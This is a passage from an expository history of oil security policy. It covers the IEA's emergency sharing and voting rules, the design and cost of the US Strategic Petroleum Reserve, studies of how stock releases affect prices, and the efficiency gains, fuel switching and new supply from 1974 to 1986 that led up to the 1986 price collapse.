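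In practice, oil companies would do most of this by redirecting cargoes. Under the Agreement, they should keep to their normal trade patterns where possible and base prices on comparable commercial sales. Members should also not try to increase their share of the world's oil in an emergency, which would shift the loss to countries outside the group.

### How sharing starts

Before 1973 the OECD had measures for dividing oil among its European members, but during the crisis Britain refused to let it use a sharing scheme. The IEA's founders made sharing start automatically unless enough members vote to stop it.

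The agency's permanent staff, the Secretariat, first reports that a loss has passed, or probably will pass, one of the triggers. A committee of officials checks the data, and the Governing Board, on which all member governments sit, then reviews the finding. These steps can take up to eight days. If the Board does not stop the measures in that time, the members have 15 days to carry them out. In 1973, tankers from the Gulf took about a month to sail around Africa to Europe, so on this schedule sharing could have begun while the last cargoes loaded before an embargo were still at sea.

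Each member has three general votes. The members also share another 100 votes, divided mainly according to how much oil they use. In 2018, when the agency had 29 members, the requirements for stopping the measures were as follows.

| Sharing to be stopped | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| With one embargoed member | 78 of the 87 general votes, or 26 countries |
| In a shortage across the group | 66 general votes, or 22 countries, and 60% of all votes |

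Blocking oil sharing is hardest when only one member needs help. The embargoed country and any three others can ensure that oil is shared by not voting against it. The United States had 42 of the 100 consumption votes, but these do not count in this decision.

These rules suit a targeted embargo, in which most members still have oil but would offend the producers by sharing it with the target. In 1973 a government had to take the initiative to help the Dutch, but under the Agreement sharing takes no initiative, and a government can tell the producers that it is legally bound to do it. The producers also have less reason to single out a country if the others will replace most of its loss, so American officials hoped that the rules would deter embargoes.

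The procedure is automatic only after the Secretariat reports a loss. If it does not report one, any member can ask the Board to act, but the Board then needs a majority to start sharing. A cautious Secretariat can therefore bring back the problem that the voting rule was meant to solve. Colgan and colleagues noted in 2011 that the Secretariat had refrained from using its authority to start formal sharing in earlier emergencies.

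### What Keohane thought the agency could do

The political scientist Robert Keohane interviewed ten IEA officials in November 1977 and read records of the Governing Board's meetings. In *The international energy agency* (1978), he found that governments had settled the major questions by bargaining, in which the United States had the most influence. The Secretariat, the United States and Germany formed a core that dominated the agency's politics.

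The Secretariat had more influence over how governments carried out what they had agreed. The agency regularly reviewed each member's energy policy, and its staff could work with sympathetic officials in national ministries. An energy ministry that wanted stronger conservation measures, for instance, could cite a critical review when arguing for them at home. But Keohane concluded that the agency's importance still depended on the support of powerful governments.

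In *International agencies and the art of the possible*, Keohane (1982) argued that people often mistake international organisations for bodies that make and enforce rules, when their more important work is to help governments agree. He developed this view after the oil crises of 1979 and 1980, when the IEA did not use its formal emergency powers. It tried to persuade governments and companies to reduce demand, share shortages fairly and avoid stockpiling that would destabilise the market.

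On this account, the agency's meetings, data and staff were useful even though nobody invoked the sharing formulas. Keohane's argument is less reassuring for a country under embargo, because informal bargaining depends on governments that may be afraid to help it.

### Doubts that states would obey

The Board's decisions are binding, but the Agreement sets no penalty for a government that ignores them. A member can also leave, though it must give a year's notice, so it could not withdraw in time to escape its duties in a sudden crisis.

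Oil & Gas Journal's *Question remains* objected that sharing works only if governments put the group's interests above their own when oil is scarce. A country with ample stocks might have to help others that had saved nothing. The reserve formula partly answers this objection for a shortage across the group, since countries without stocks get no extra oil, but it doesn't answer it for an embargo on one member.

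During the Gulf crisis of 1990, *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil*, in the same journal, predicted that Japan and Germany would probably refuse to share oil if asked. It also called the 7% trigger arbitrary and too loosely measured. The prediction was an editorial judgement, and it went untested because the agency never ordered the two countries to share.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, raised more practical doubts in the early 1980s. It found errors in the agency's data, no adequate way to settle price disputes, and a misleading picture of emergency stocks. The Agreement's definitions help explain the misleading picture, because they count oil at the bottom of storage tanks and oil that refineries need for daily operations. At first, members deducted only 10% for oil they could not use.

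Companies could easily disagree over the price of shared oil. In a shortage, single cargoes can sell for far more than oil under contract, as Iran's auction in December 1973 had shown. A company told to give up a cargo would want the single-cargo price, while the buyer would argue for the lower contract price. The IEA revised its guidelines in 1983, but GAO found in a later report that the agency still had no binding arbitration to settle such disputes quickly. The United States was also the only member that neither had nor planned a programme to spread the cost of sharing fairly among its oil companies.

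GAO expected the United States to send oil to other members in most disruptions, but to benefit from the sharing system in an embargo like that of 1973. The United States would therefore have to accept frequent small losses in return for protection against a rarer event.

Changes in the oil trade made sharing harder too. In 1973 the large Western companies could reroute oil because they handled most of the trade. By 1981 governments were buying much more oil directly from producing states, and Alm (1981) thought these deals raised serious questions about whether the sharing agreement could work. A government that has bargained for its own supply has a strong reason to keep it, and its contract may limit where the oil can go.

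### Coordinated stock releases

The 7% trigger also excluded losses that could do serious harm. With a short-run elasticity of 0.05, a 5% loss would almost triple the price, but if it were spread evenly across the members, it would not start any formal sharing.

In 1984 the Governing Board created a looser procedure, called coordinated emergency response measures, that lets members agree to release stocks together even when the supply loss is below 7%. Colgan and colleagues report that members came to prefer these releases to sharing oil because they favoured market-based solutions.

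A release adds oil to the market without assigning it to any country. If producers embargo C, then A and B can sell oil from their stocks, and C can buy that oil or other cargoes it frees up. Governments do not have to order companies to send oil abroad or work out what each country is owed. A release was especially convenient under American law because, according to OpenJurist's *Authorities With Respect to International Energy Program*, the government could not make rules requiring companies to allocate oil to other members until the Agreement's formal sharing had begun.

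The agency now bases a release on a broader assessment than the 7% calculation. The IEA's *Oil Security Policy* explains that the Secretariat estimates the loss, the commercial stocks available and the spare capacity that producers could bring on at short notice. Members can also switch fuels, raise their own output within 30 days or temporarily relax fuel standards. Since 2002 the agency has held regular exercises to train officials in the procedure, according to its *Oil security and emergency response*.

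Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* called for the members to go further and abolish the duty to share. It argued that stocks can prevent panic buying only if traders believe the oil will reach the market, and that the sharing duty made them doubt this. But abolition would remove an embargoed country's only guarantee of a definite quantity of oil. A stock release helps that country only if it can pay the market price and find a willing seller.

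Coordinated releases also leave governments tempted to let others bear the cost. Extra oil from one country's stocks lowers the price for every buyer, including governments that release nothing and countries outside the IEA. Keohane and Victor (2013), in *The Transnational Politics of Energy*, regard international coordination on building oil stockpiles as inherently difficult. They recommend working in small groups and choosing commitments that fit each country's own interests as far as possible. Holding stocks fits those interests better than giving oil away, because a government can also use its reserve to protect its own consumers.

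## Strategic petroleum stocks: design, cost and effect

A coordinated release works only if governments have oil to release and can get it to refineries in time. In October 1973 America's stocks belonged to companies and were mostly in the wrong places. On 22 December 1975 President Ford signed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which provided for a government-owned Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

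### Building the American reserve

Congress allowed the government to store up to 1 billion barrels of oil. The Federal Energy Administration's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Plan (Public Law 94-163, Section 154)* aimed for 150 million barrels by 1978 and 500 million by 1982. According to GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), 500 million barrels was about what the country had imported during the three consecutive months when imports were highest. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), studies in the 1970s recommended anything from 250 million barrels to more than 1 billion, because nobody knew how large the next loss would be or how long it would last.

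The United States began filling the reserve in July 1977 but soon fell behind schedule. In August 1982 the reserve held about 270 million barrels, little more than half the target for that year. It passed 500 million later in the decade and peaked at nearly 727 million around the end of 2009. Sales ordered by Congress and a large release in 2022 reduced it to 347 million by July 2023. The reserve had partly recovered when the 2026 war with Iran led to another large release. Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982* reported late in 2026 that it was back to 270 million barrels.

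The oil lies in 60 caverns, thousands of feet down in salt formations near the Gulf Coast of Texas and Louisiana. Engineers made the caverns by dissolving the salt with water. To take oil out, operators pump fresh water into the bottom of a cavern, and the oil, which floats on the water, leaves through a well. To refill the cavern, they pump in oil, which pushes out the salty water. They must dispose of that water deep underground or at sea.

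The caverns wear out with use. The fresh water used to withdraw the oil dissolves some of the surrounding salt, so each withdrawal makes a cavern larger and leaves less salt between it and its neighbours. The government designed its caverns for five full withdrawals.

The reserve is designed to release up to 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days, starting within 13 days of an order. In December 2025 the Department of Energy estimated the actual maximum at 2.7 million, because one of the four sites was closed for construction and some caverns held too little oil. GAO adds that commercial pipelines and tanks had little room for extra oil, so refineries might not have received even that much.

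Selling the oil also takes time. *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?* (Kilian and Zhou, 2019), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, describes the sale that followed Hurricane Katrina. President Bush declared an emergency on 2 September 2005. The Department of Energy invited bids four days later and had announced the results by 14 September. The buyers then had to move the oil to their refineries. Companies' own stocks have to last through these first weeks.

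### What the reserve costs

The oil costs far more than the caverns and pumps. The department estimated that the 250 million barrels it needed to fill the reserve would cost about $20 billion at $80 a barrel. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up that much money costs $1 billion a year. The government can get the money back by selling the oil, and makes a profit if it sells during a crisis.

By comparison, the current programme to replace worn-out pumps, pipes and tanks has a budget of $1.4 billion. The department has dropped much of the planned work, including everything at one of the four sites, to stay within budget. Its *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Annual Report for Calendar Year 2023* (2026) attributes more than $240 million of cost overruns to the 2022 release. GAO puts the separate backlog of major repairs at about $230 million. These sums are small next to the value of the oil, but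 without the repairs the government cannot get the oil out quickly.

### Days of cover and daily rate

Governments usually describe a reserve by its days of cover:

days of cover = barrels in stock ÷ net imports per day

In 2017 the American reserve held enough oil to replace 139 days of net imports of 4.871 million barrels a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2017). But it was designed to release at most 4.4 million barrels a day. Even at that rate, a loss of all those imports would have left the country short by nearly half a million barrels a day from the start.

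The size of a stock determines how long it lasts, while the pumps and pipelines determine how much of a shortage it can fill on any one day. A country that imports 5 million barrels a day and holds 500 million barrels has 100 days of cover, but if it can withdraw only 2.7 million barrels a day, the stock can replace just over half of those imports.

| Imports lost (mb/d) | Supplied from stock (mb/d) | Still missing (mb/d) | Days until the stock is empty |
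|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 500 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 200 |
| 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 185 |

If all imports stop, the country is short 2.3 mb/d from the first day, and doubling the stock would not help until day 186. The country would do better to spend the money on pumps and pipelines. The table also overstates what the stock can supply, because the last barrels come out slowly. Andy Lipow, an oil consultant quoted by Scripps News, compares this to emptying a milk carton.

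Days of cover can also understate a country's need for a reserve. The United States became a net exporter of petroleum in 2020, so by this measure it no longer needs one. But American fuel prices still follow the world price, so a loss of oil elsewhere raises them.

### Stocks in Europe and Japan

The six members of the European Economic Community had stockpiling rules before the embargo. In 1968 they agreed to hold enough oil for 65 days of consumption, and in 1972 they raised this to 90 days. They relied largely on companies to hold the stocks, whereas the American government owns its reserve and stores only crude oil.

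Many countries now combine public and private stocks. In 2010 Japan's government held 324 million barrels at 11 sites, mostly in tanks, though one site used eight moored tankers. Japanese companies held another 259 million barrels, partly as refined products. Germany has a stockholding association for the industry, and Poland requires oil companies to hold about 73 days' supply. Ireland has kept some of its stocks in other European countries and bought options on oil that others own.

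Company stocks cost the government little, because the companies pay for them and pass the cost on to their customers. They are also closer to refineries and filling stations, and those held as products such as petrol are ready to use. Ready-to-use products mattered after Hurricane Katrina, which shut refineries along the Gulf Coast and left the United States shorter of petrol than of crude. The government offered 30 million barrels of crude for sale but sold only 11 million.

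However, a government has less control over oil it does not own. It usually releases company stocks by lowering the amount that companies must hold, and a company that expects prices to rise further may keep the oil anyway. If the oil is stored abroad, the host government may also ban exports in a crisis, as Italy did in 1973.

### Why companies store too little by themselves

A company can profit by buying oil when it is cheap and selling it in a shortage. Suppose oil costs $12 a barrel, and storage and interest come to $2 a year. There is a one in five chance that a crisis next year will raise the price to $36, and otherwise it will stay at $12. On average, the company can expect to sell for:

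(0.2 × $36) + (0.8 × $12) = $16.80

After costs of $14, the company expects to make $2.80 a barrel. If it thinks the government would cap the price at $18 in a crisis, the average price it expects falls from $16.80 to $13.20. It would then expect to lose 80 cents a barrel, so it stores nothing.

American companies had good reason to expect a price cap, because the law that created the reserve also extended Nixon's price controls on oil into 1979. The government could have promised not to cap prices in the next shortage, but companies would have doubted that it would keep the promise while voters were queuing for petrol. Even without controls, a company would ignore part of the benefit of its stock, because it earns nothing from the jobs saved when that stock limits a price rise.

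A public stock partly replaces private ones. Companies that expect the government to sell oil in a shortage also expect lower prices then, so they store less. In the extreme case, they hold one barrel fewer for every barrel the government adds, and the country is no safer. Kilian and Zhou, drawing on a 1982 study by Brian Wright and Jeffrey Williams, say this one-for-one offset makes sense if the government and companies can store oil equally cheaply and nothing distorts the market. Under those conditions, companies would store the right amount without a public reserve. Price controls distort the market, so they strengthen the case for a public stock.

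The replacement seems to be partial. Kilian and Zhou find that when the government unexpectedly releases oil, other stocks tend to rise in the short run, offsetting some of the release. Over longer periods, the other stocks tend to fall too.

### Who gains from a release

When a country releases oil from its stocks, most of the benefit goes to other countries. If importers had released 1 million barrels a day in 1973, the world would have lost about 5.3% of its oil instead of 7%. The price would have reached about $8.25 a barrel instead of $11.65, assuming the elasticity implied by that year's price rise. Every buyer, in any country, would have saved $3.40 a barrel.

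Suppose one country had released all of this oil while importing 6 of the 34 million barrels a day traded internationally. It would have saved about $20 million a day on its imports, while the other importers together would have saved about $95 million a day without storing anything. The country would also have earned money by selling its oil at the high price, so it has some reason to hold a stock, but its own gain is smaller than the total benefit to importers.

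The IEA's 90-day rule is meant to stop members from relying on one another's stocks in this way. The rule no longer applies to the United States because the country is a net exporter, but it is still expected to supply just over 40% of any joint release.

### Whether a stock can deter a cutoff

The 1973 cuts were profitable, but a large enough stock could have made them unprofitable. A producer that cuts its output by a quarter needs the price to rise by a third to earn as much as before. By the same elasticity, the price rises by a third when world supply falls by about 1.5%. To keep the 1973 shortfall that small, importers would have had to release about 3.1 million barrels a day. A usable stock of 500 million barrels would have lasted about 160 days at that rate, slightly longer than the embargo on the United States.

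A stock also makes a cutoff less useful politically, because it gives governments more time to respond. Japan issued its second, more pro-Arab statement five weeks after the first production cut. If it had been confident of several months' supply, it could have waited to see whether the producers would keep cutting. The American government's 1977 plan for the reserve listed avoiding "undue pressure" on domestic and foreign policy among its aims.

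But a producer can respond by cutting more or waiting longer. The 80% cut that Yamani threatened in 1973 would have removed about 16 mb/d, nearly four times the American reserve's maximum design rate. A stock also runs out eventually, while a producer can still sell the oil it left in the ground. A government may therefore hold back part of its stock in case the crisis gets worse, even though this means accepting higher prices at the start.

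There is little evidence that oil stocks deter cutoffs. The Department of Energy calls the size of the reserve a "significant deterrent to oil import cutoffs", according to Rigzone's *How Full Is the USA Strategic Petroleum Reserve?* (2026), but the department runs the reserve and has an interest in saying so. If a stock did prevent a cutoff, there would be little sign of it. The reserve held 415 million barrels in February 2026, but Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz after American and Israeli forces attacked the country. However, Iran was at war, and a stock is more likely to deter a government that is deciding whether a cutoff is in its interest.

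### Measured effects on the price

It is hard to tell how much a stock release lowers the oil price, since the price might have fallen anyway. In early 1991 the price dropped steeply after the United States released oil, but the Gulf War was also going well for the allies and OPEC members were producing more.

Kilian and Zhou try to separate these causes with a statistical model of the world oil market from 1977 to 2018. They estimate how production, economic activity, oil stocks and the price normally affect one another from month to month. They treat any change in the reserve that these relationships do not explain as a policy decision, and then simulate how those decisions affected the price.

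| Episode | Change in the real price of oil | Dollars per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| Release during the Gulf crisis, 1990–91 | −6% | −2 |
| Release after Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | −6% | −3 |
| Release during the Libyan crisis, 2011 | −11% | −12 |
| First filling, 1977–90 | +9% | +1 |
| Expansion, 2001–05 | +18% | +3 |

Kilian and Zhou call the effects of the releases modest, and the first two releases had less effect than officials claimed. But the releases were small. The 2011 release came to 30.6 million barrels, less than half a day's world consumption, so an 11% fall in price is surprisingly large. Other IEA members also released stocks in all three emergencies, and may have caused some of the effect. On the other hand, Kilian and Zhou think their method may miss part of the market's reaction to the 2011 sale, which the government announced the month before the oil moved.

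Because the model also assumes that a release does not raise the price during the first year, the study estimates the size of any price fall but does not test whether releases lower the price. For a single unexpected release of 1.8 million barrels, the estimates range from no effect to a 3% fall within three months.

The table also shows that filling a reserve can raise the price of oil. The first filling raised it by as much as 29%, or $4 a barrel, because the government was adding to demand in an already tight market. American law requires the government both to keep the cost of the reserve down and to minimise the country's vulnerability to a severe interruption. These aims conflict after a crisis, when the reserve is low and oil is expensive.

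### Political releases and slow refilling

The president may order a full release in a "severe energy supply interruption". The statutory definition, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Statutory Authority for an SPR Drawdown*, requires a national shortage of significant scope and duration that could do major harm to safety or the economy. But the president decides whether these conditions apply, and may be tempted to release oil because voters dislike expensive petrol. The Council on Foreign Relations warns against using the reserve to manage prices, partly for this reason. It adds that high prices encourage consumers to use less oil and producers to supply more.

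In 2022 Republicans accused the Biden administration of using the record sale of 180 million barrels as a "political tool", which the administration denied (Somasekhar and Gardner, 2026, *Stocks of oil in US Strategic Petroleum Reserve falls to lowest since 1983*). The sale followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which posed a real threat to supply, so the motive is hard to establish.

Congress has ordered the sale of nearly 170 million barrels from the reserve, mostly to raise money for the federal budget rather than to address oil supplies. By comparison, the four emergency releases that the United States made with other IEA members up to 2025 totaled 239 million barrels. Congress also took back $10.4 billion of the proceeds from the 2022 sales, money that could have bought new oil, although it cancelled planned sales of 140 million barrels at the same time.

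Refilling the reserve is slow even when there is money for it. Engineers designed it to release oil about six times faster than it takes oil in. In December 2025 it could take in only 440,000 barrels a day, mainly because of construction and trouble disposing of brine. At that rate, refilling it from 270 million barrels to its practical capacity of 680 million would take more than two and a half years.

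For its 2026 release, the government lent oil to companies, which must return it later with extra barrels as a premium. This refills the reserve without new spending by Congress. But the oil they return has to come off the market, which pushes the price up again. Kilian and Zhou found this pattern in a loan programme that began in 2000. The programme lowered the price by as much as 14% at first, but by its end the price was about $2 a barrel higher than it would otherwise have been.

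## Efficiency, fuel switching and new oil supply, 1974 to 1986

Strategic stocks can replace lost oil for a few months. In the decade after the embargo, the importers also reduced their need for OPEC oil by using oil more efficiently, burning other fuels in their power stations and buying oil from new fields outside OPEC. These changes took years. World oil consumption kept growing until 1979, though more slowly than before, then fell by about 10% in four years, and in 1986 the price collapsed.

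### Fuel-economy standards for American cars

The 1975 act that created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve also set fuel-economy standards for new cars, known as Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards. Each manufacturer had to meet an average across all the cars it sold in a year, so it could still sell large cars if it sold enough small ones. Congress set the average for 1978 to 1980 and for 1985, and the Department of Transportation set it for the years between. Light trucks, such as vans and pickups, had easier standards.

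The US Department of Energy has published the average fuel economy of new vehicles, in miles per gallon (mpg), for each year since 1975.

| Model year | Standard for cars (mpg) | Average of new cars and light trucks (mpg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | None | 13.1 |
| 1978 | 18 | 15.8 |
| 1979 | 19 | 15.9 |
| 1980 | 20 | 19.2 |
| 1982 | 24 | 21.1 |
| 1985 | 27.5 | 21.3 |

The averages are lower than the standards partly because they include light trucks and partly because the government reduces its test results by about 15% to match ordinary driving. The average reached 22.0 mpg in 1987, when a new vehicle used 40% less fuel per mile than one sold in 1975.

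The savings grew as new vehicles replaced old ones. Greene (1997), in *Why CAFE Worked*, calculated that American vehicles would have used about 45 billion more gallons of fuel in 1995, or 2.9 mb/d, if they had still averaged 13.1 mpg. This estimate allows for people driving more when each mile costs less, which cancels only 10–20% of the saving. But it counts the whole improvement since 1975, including any part that higher petrol prices would have brought about without standards.

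### Standards or petrol prices

The timing suggests that both standards and prices mattered. The largest one-year gain in fuel economy, 3.3 mpg, came in 1980. The standard for cars rose by only 1 mpg that year, but the Iranian revolution had just set off a second oil shock, which doubled the price of crude. Oil became cheaper between 1982 and 1985, but average fuel economy still edged up while the standard for cars rose from 24 to 27.5 mpg.

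Greene (1990), in *CAFE or Price?*, tried to separate the effects of the standards and petrol prices using manufacturers' figures for 1978 to 1989. His model assumes that a carmaker bears a cost both when its cars miss the standard and when their fuel economy differs from what buyers want at current petrol prices. He found that the standards had perhaps twice as much influence as prices. But Robert Crandall and colleagues argued that the standards could not have affected American car design much in the 1970s, and Mayo and Mathis found no statistically significant effect for 1978 to 1984.

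In his later paper, Greene explains why buyers might demand too little fuel economy. An efficient car costs more to buy, which offsets much of the saving on fuel. He estimates that an improvement of 5 to 10 mpg changed the overall cost to a typical buyer by only about $100. Few people would compare cars that carefully for $100, and a manufacturer that redesigned all its models risked losing customers to its rivals. A standard reduces this risk because all manufacturers have to improve together. But these estimates date from the 1990s, when petrol was cheap. Buyers had more to gain in 1980, and they responded quickly that year.

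### Energy saving across the economy

By 1985 the United States was 32% more oil-efficient than in 1973, according to *Old Money*, a history column in the financial magazine GlobalCapital. Japan and France did better, cutting the oil they used per unit of economic output by roughly half. These figures include fuel switching as well as efficiency, since a country that replaces an oil-fired power station with a nuclear one uses less oil without saving any electricity.

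Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, looked for a change in how efficiently Americans used fossil fuels, combining oil, coal and gas into a single measure of energy. In their model, the economy produces output from energy and a combination of labour and capital. The elasticity of substitution, *ε*, measures how easily businesses can use more labour and capital in place of energy. If it is zero, they cannot do so without new technology.

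The American data point to a value close to zero. When energy prices rose, the share of national output spent on energy rose almost in step, so users were mostly paying more for nearly the same quantity. The level of energy-saving technology then follows from output, energy use and energy's share of output:

energy-saving technology = (output ÷ energy used) × (energy's share ÷ *γ*)^(*ε* ÷ (*ε* − 1))

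The constant *γ* does not affect the growth rate. With *ε* set at 0.02, the exponent is about −0.02, so doubling energy's share changes the result by only 1.4%. The measure is, in effect, output per unit of fossil energy.

Economic output per unit of energy grew by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. Over 12 years, the earlier rate reduces the energy needed for the same output by about 1%, and the later rate reduces it by 26%.

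The growth of service industries could produce a similar result, because an office uses less energy than a steelworks. But Hassler and colleagues found the same change of trend within manufacturing, though somewhat weaker. A larger problem is that their measure leaves out nuclear power, so a utility that replaces oil with uranium appears to be saving energy. The method also doesn't show whether higher prices or government policy caused the change.

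While energy-saving technology improved faster, technology that saves labour and capital improved more slowly. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as research effort shifting toward saving whatever had become expensive. On that view, part of the productivity slowdown of the 1970s resulted from the effort to use less energy.

### Replacing oil in power stations

Electricity generation was the easiest large use of oil to replace. A power station needs heat to make steam, and coal, gas or uranium can provide it as well as oil. Utilities that already owned coal-fired stations could run those more and their oil-fired stations less, without waiting for new ones to be built. Cars and aircraft had no comparable substitute for oil.

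France changed the most. In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that the country would order 13 large nuclear reactors within two years. The state utility, Électricité de France, built many copies of a few standard designs, and the first reactors of the programme started up around 1980. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8% in 1973 to 65% in 1985, while oil's share fell from about 40% to a few per cent.

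This was mainly the result of policy. American utilities faced the same world oil price but cancelled dozens of reactors in those years. In France, one state company ordered the reactors and the government backed its borrowing. The company also built more reactors than France needed, because electricity demand grew less than planners had expected.

Japan spread its risk among several fuels. It had been buying liquefied natural gas (gas cooled to a liquid for shipping) from Alaska since 1969, and after the embargo it signed long-term contracts with other suppliers. It also built nuclear and coal-fired power stations. Oil produced almost three-quarters of Japan's electricity in 1973 but little more than a quarter by 1985, when gas and nuclear power each supplied a similar share.

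Japan still had to import its gas and coal, and most of its oil came from the Gulf, as before. Ichiro Kutani, a Japanese energy researcher, warned that the gains in self-sufficiency were fragile, according to Coates Ulrichsen and colleagues. When Japan shut its nuclear plants after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, the share of its energy that it produced itself fell from 20% to 6%.

In the United States, power companies replaced oil mainly with coal. Darmstadter, in Resources, says the oil shock gave the coal industry a reprieve and in effect ended the use of oil for generating power. American utilities still burned more oil in 1978 than in 1973, but by 1985 oil's share of electricity had fallen from about 17% to 4%. The second price shock explains such a fast decline in existing power stations better than a 1978 law that restricted the use of oil and gas in new ones.

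The switch to coal also increased carbon dioxide emissions. PE Media Network's *The long march to energy independence* calls climate change the worst unintended result of the energy policies that followed the embargo.

### The North Sea, Alaska and Mexico

Oil companies had found most of the important new oil before the embargo, including the first large North Sea and Alaskan fields in the late 1960s. Higher prices made these fields and many smaller ones worth developing, but development was still slow. Companies had to build platforms that could stand in deep, stormy water in the North Sea, and an 800-mile pipeline across frozen ground in Alaska.

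| Approximate output (mb/d) | 1973 | 1985 | When large-scale output began |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and Norwegian North Sea | Almost none | 3.3 | Mid-1970s |
| Alaska | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1977 |
| Mexico | 0.5 | 2.7 | Late 1970s |

The three regions added about 7 mb/d, one and a half times what the Arab producers had withheld in December 1973, but this took more than a decade. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) notes that supply outside OPEC grew quite slowly until 1976. Brazil, Egypt, India, Malaysia and Oman, all smaller producers, together doubled their output between 1979 and 1985, to 3 mb/d.

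Policy mattered most in Alaska, where lawsuits over environmental damage had blocked the pipeline for years. In November 1973, during the embargo, Congress authorised construction and barred further challenges on environmental grounds. Elsewhere in the United States, high prices did little to raise output. American output in 1985 was 7% below its 1970 peak, and without Alaska it would have been 25% below. Price controls had discouraged drilling until the government removed them between 1979 and 1981, but the older fields were also running down.

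The new fields did not change where most of the world's oil lay. The only substantial discovery outside OPEC after 1973 was in Mexico. According to Gately, the United States, Canada and the North Sea had about three decades of oil left at 1985 production rates, while most Gulf producers could sustain their much reduced output for more than a century.

### Project Independence and synthetic fuels

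In November 1973 President Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan to end American dependence on foreign energy by 1980. Instead, imports rose to almost half of American oil consumption in 1977, a much higher share than before the embargo. New supplies took too long to develop, and price controls encouraged consumption. Even independence would not have protected Americans from the world price, as Darmstadter points out in Resources.

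The government also tried to replace oil with liquid fuels made from coal and from shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to subsidise these fuels, with a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Production fell far short of that. Exxon abandoned its largest shale project in 1982, and Congress closed the corporation within a few years.

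Economists had expected synthetic fuels to put a ceiling on the oil price, reasoning that buyers would switch if oil cost more. But engineers found the processes much more expensive than they had thought, and by 1981 a major comparison of energy models assumed a cost of $60 a barrel. Gately adds that the ceiling could work only in the very long run, because building enough plants might take three decades or more. Once oil prices began to fall in the early 1980s, the plants had no prospect of paying for themselves.

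The synthetic fuels programme failed because it depended on oil staying expensive. Cheap oil also weakened the fuel-economy standards, but much less. General Motors and Ford complained that falling petrol prices had moved buyers back to larger cars, and the government lowered the standard for cars from 27.5 to 26 mpg for model years 1986 to 1988.

### Why demand falls more after ten years than after one

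Demand responds more as the years pass, because people replace their cars and boilers, and expensive oil makes them choose something more efficient or something that runs on another fuel. Greene gives the expected life of an American car built in 1970 as 10.7 years. If owners replace about one-eleventh of the old equipment each year, the price elasticity of demand grows like this:

elasticity after *t* years = *L* × (1 − (10/11)^*t*)

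*L* is the elasticity once people have replaced everything. The 1973 price rise implies a short-run elasticity of about 0.05. If that is the elasticity after one year, *L* is 0.55.

| Time since the price rise | Elasticity | Fall in demand if the price doubles | Fall in demand if the price triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05 | 3% | 5% |
| 5 years | 0.21 | 13% | 20% |
| 10 years | 0.34 | 21% | 31% |

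These falls are relative to what people would otherwise have used, so total consumption can still rise in a growing economy. In 1985 the real price of oil was about three times its level before the crisis. For that increase, the formula predicts 32% less oil per unit of output after 11 years. This matches the American figure, but partly by luck, because the price had been even higher around 1980, while price controls had shielded Americans from some of the increase. Japan and France halved their oil use per unit of output over the same period, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6.

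All these figures include the effects of policy, so the response to price alone was smaller. Early studies of petrol estimated a long-run price elasticity close to 1. Later studies, with more years of data, found that the amount people drove hardly responded to the cost of fuel, with an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. Most of the saving therefore came from more fuel-efficient cars, and standards account for some of that.

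Experts misjudged these delays in both directions. In March 1974 the economist Milton Friedman wrote that the Arab producers could not keep the price at $10 for long even if they cut their output to zero. By 1980 the price was far above $10, and most forecasters expected further increases. Gately reviews a study of ten leading models made in 1980 and 1981. None projected a lower price in 2000 than in 1980, and only one projected a fall in demand for OPEC oil comparable to the actual one. The forecasters had underestimated how much of the response to the first price rise was still to come.

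A fall in oil prices does not fully undo these changes. Dargay and Gately, whose results Greene reports, estimated an elasticity of about 0.21 for American transport when oil prices rise but only 0.04 when they fall. When petrol gets cheaper, owners do not scrap their efficient cars, and engineers still know how to build them. New American vehicles became slightly less efficient after 1987, but in 2004 they still averaged 19.3 mpg, far above the 1975 figure.

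### OPEC's shrinking market

After 1973, OPEC announced a price and its members produced whatever the market would buy at that price. OPEC was therefore the residual supplier. If world demand fell by 1 million barrels a day, or other countries produced that much more, OPEC sold that much less.

Until 1979 this did OPEC little harm. The second shock then doubled the price again, and the members raised their contract prices to match what panicking buyers were paying for single cargoes. Gately thinks they mistook those bids for a price that could last. Between 1980 and 1985 demand for OPEC oil fell by about 12 mb/d. Lower world consumption accounts for 5 to 7 mb/d of that drop, and extra output from other producers accounts for the rest. OPEC's share of world output fell from more than half in 1973 to below 30%.

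The 1973 shock alone would probably not have done this. World oil demand was growing again by 1976, and most analysts then thought OPEC could keep its new price. The response to the first shock was still building when the second came, so no one can say exactly how much each contributed.

From 1982 OPEC set production quotas for its members, and Saudi Arabia acted as "swing producer", adjusting its own output to defend the price, according to *OPEC’s fading market power*, a page from the Norwegian industrial history project Industriminne. Other members exceeded their quotas, so Saudi Arabia had to cut further. Oil & Gas 360's *The 1980s* reports that Saudi output fell from more than 10 million barrels a day in late 1980 to 2.3 million in August 1985. Kuwait cut its output by almost 60% between 1979 and 1985, and Libya by almost half.

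### The price collapse of 1986

In September 1985 the Saudi oil minister, Yamani, gave up defending the price of oil and sharply increased production. According to The National, he wanted a price crash that would discipline the other OPEC members and drive out expensive producers elsewhere.

To win back customers, Saudi Arabia introduced "netback" pricing, which set the price of crude at what the refiner later earned from petrol, heating oil and other products, minus a guaranteed margin for the refiner. Normally a refiner loses money if prices fall while its oil is at sea. Under netback contracts the producer bore that loss, so refiners could buy as much as they wanted without that risk. Other OPEC members adopted similar terms.

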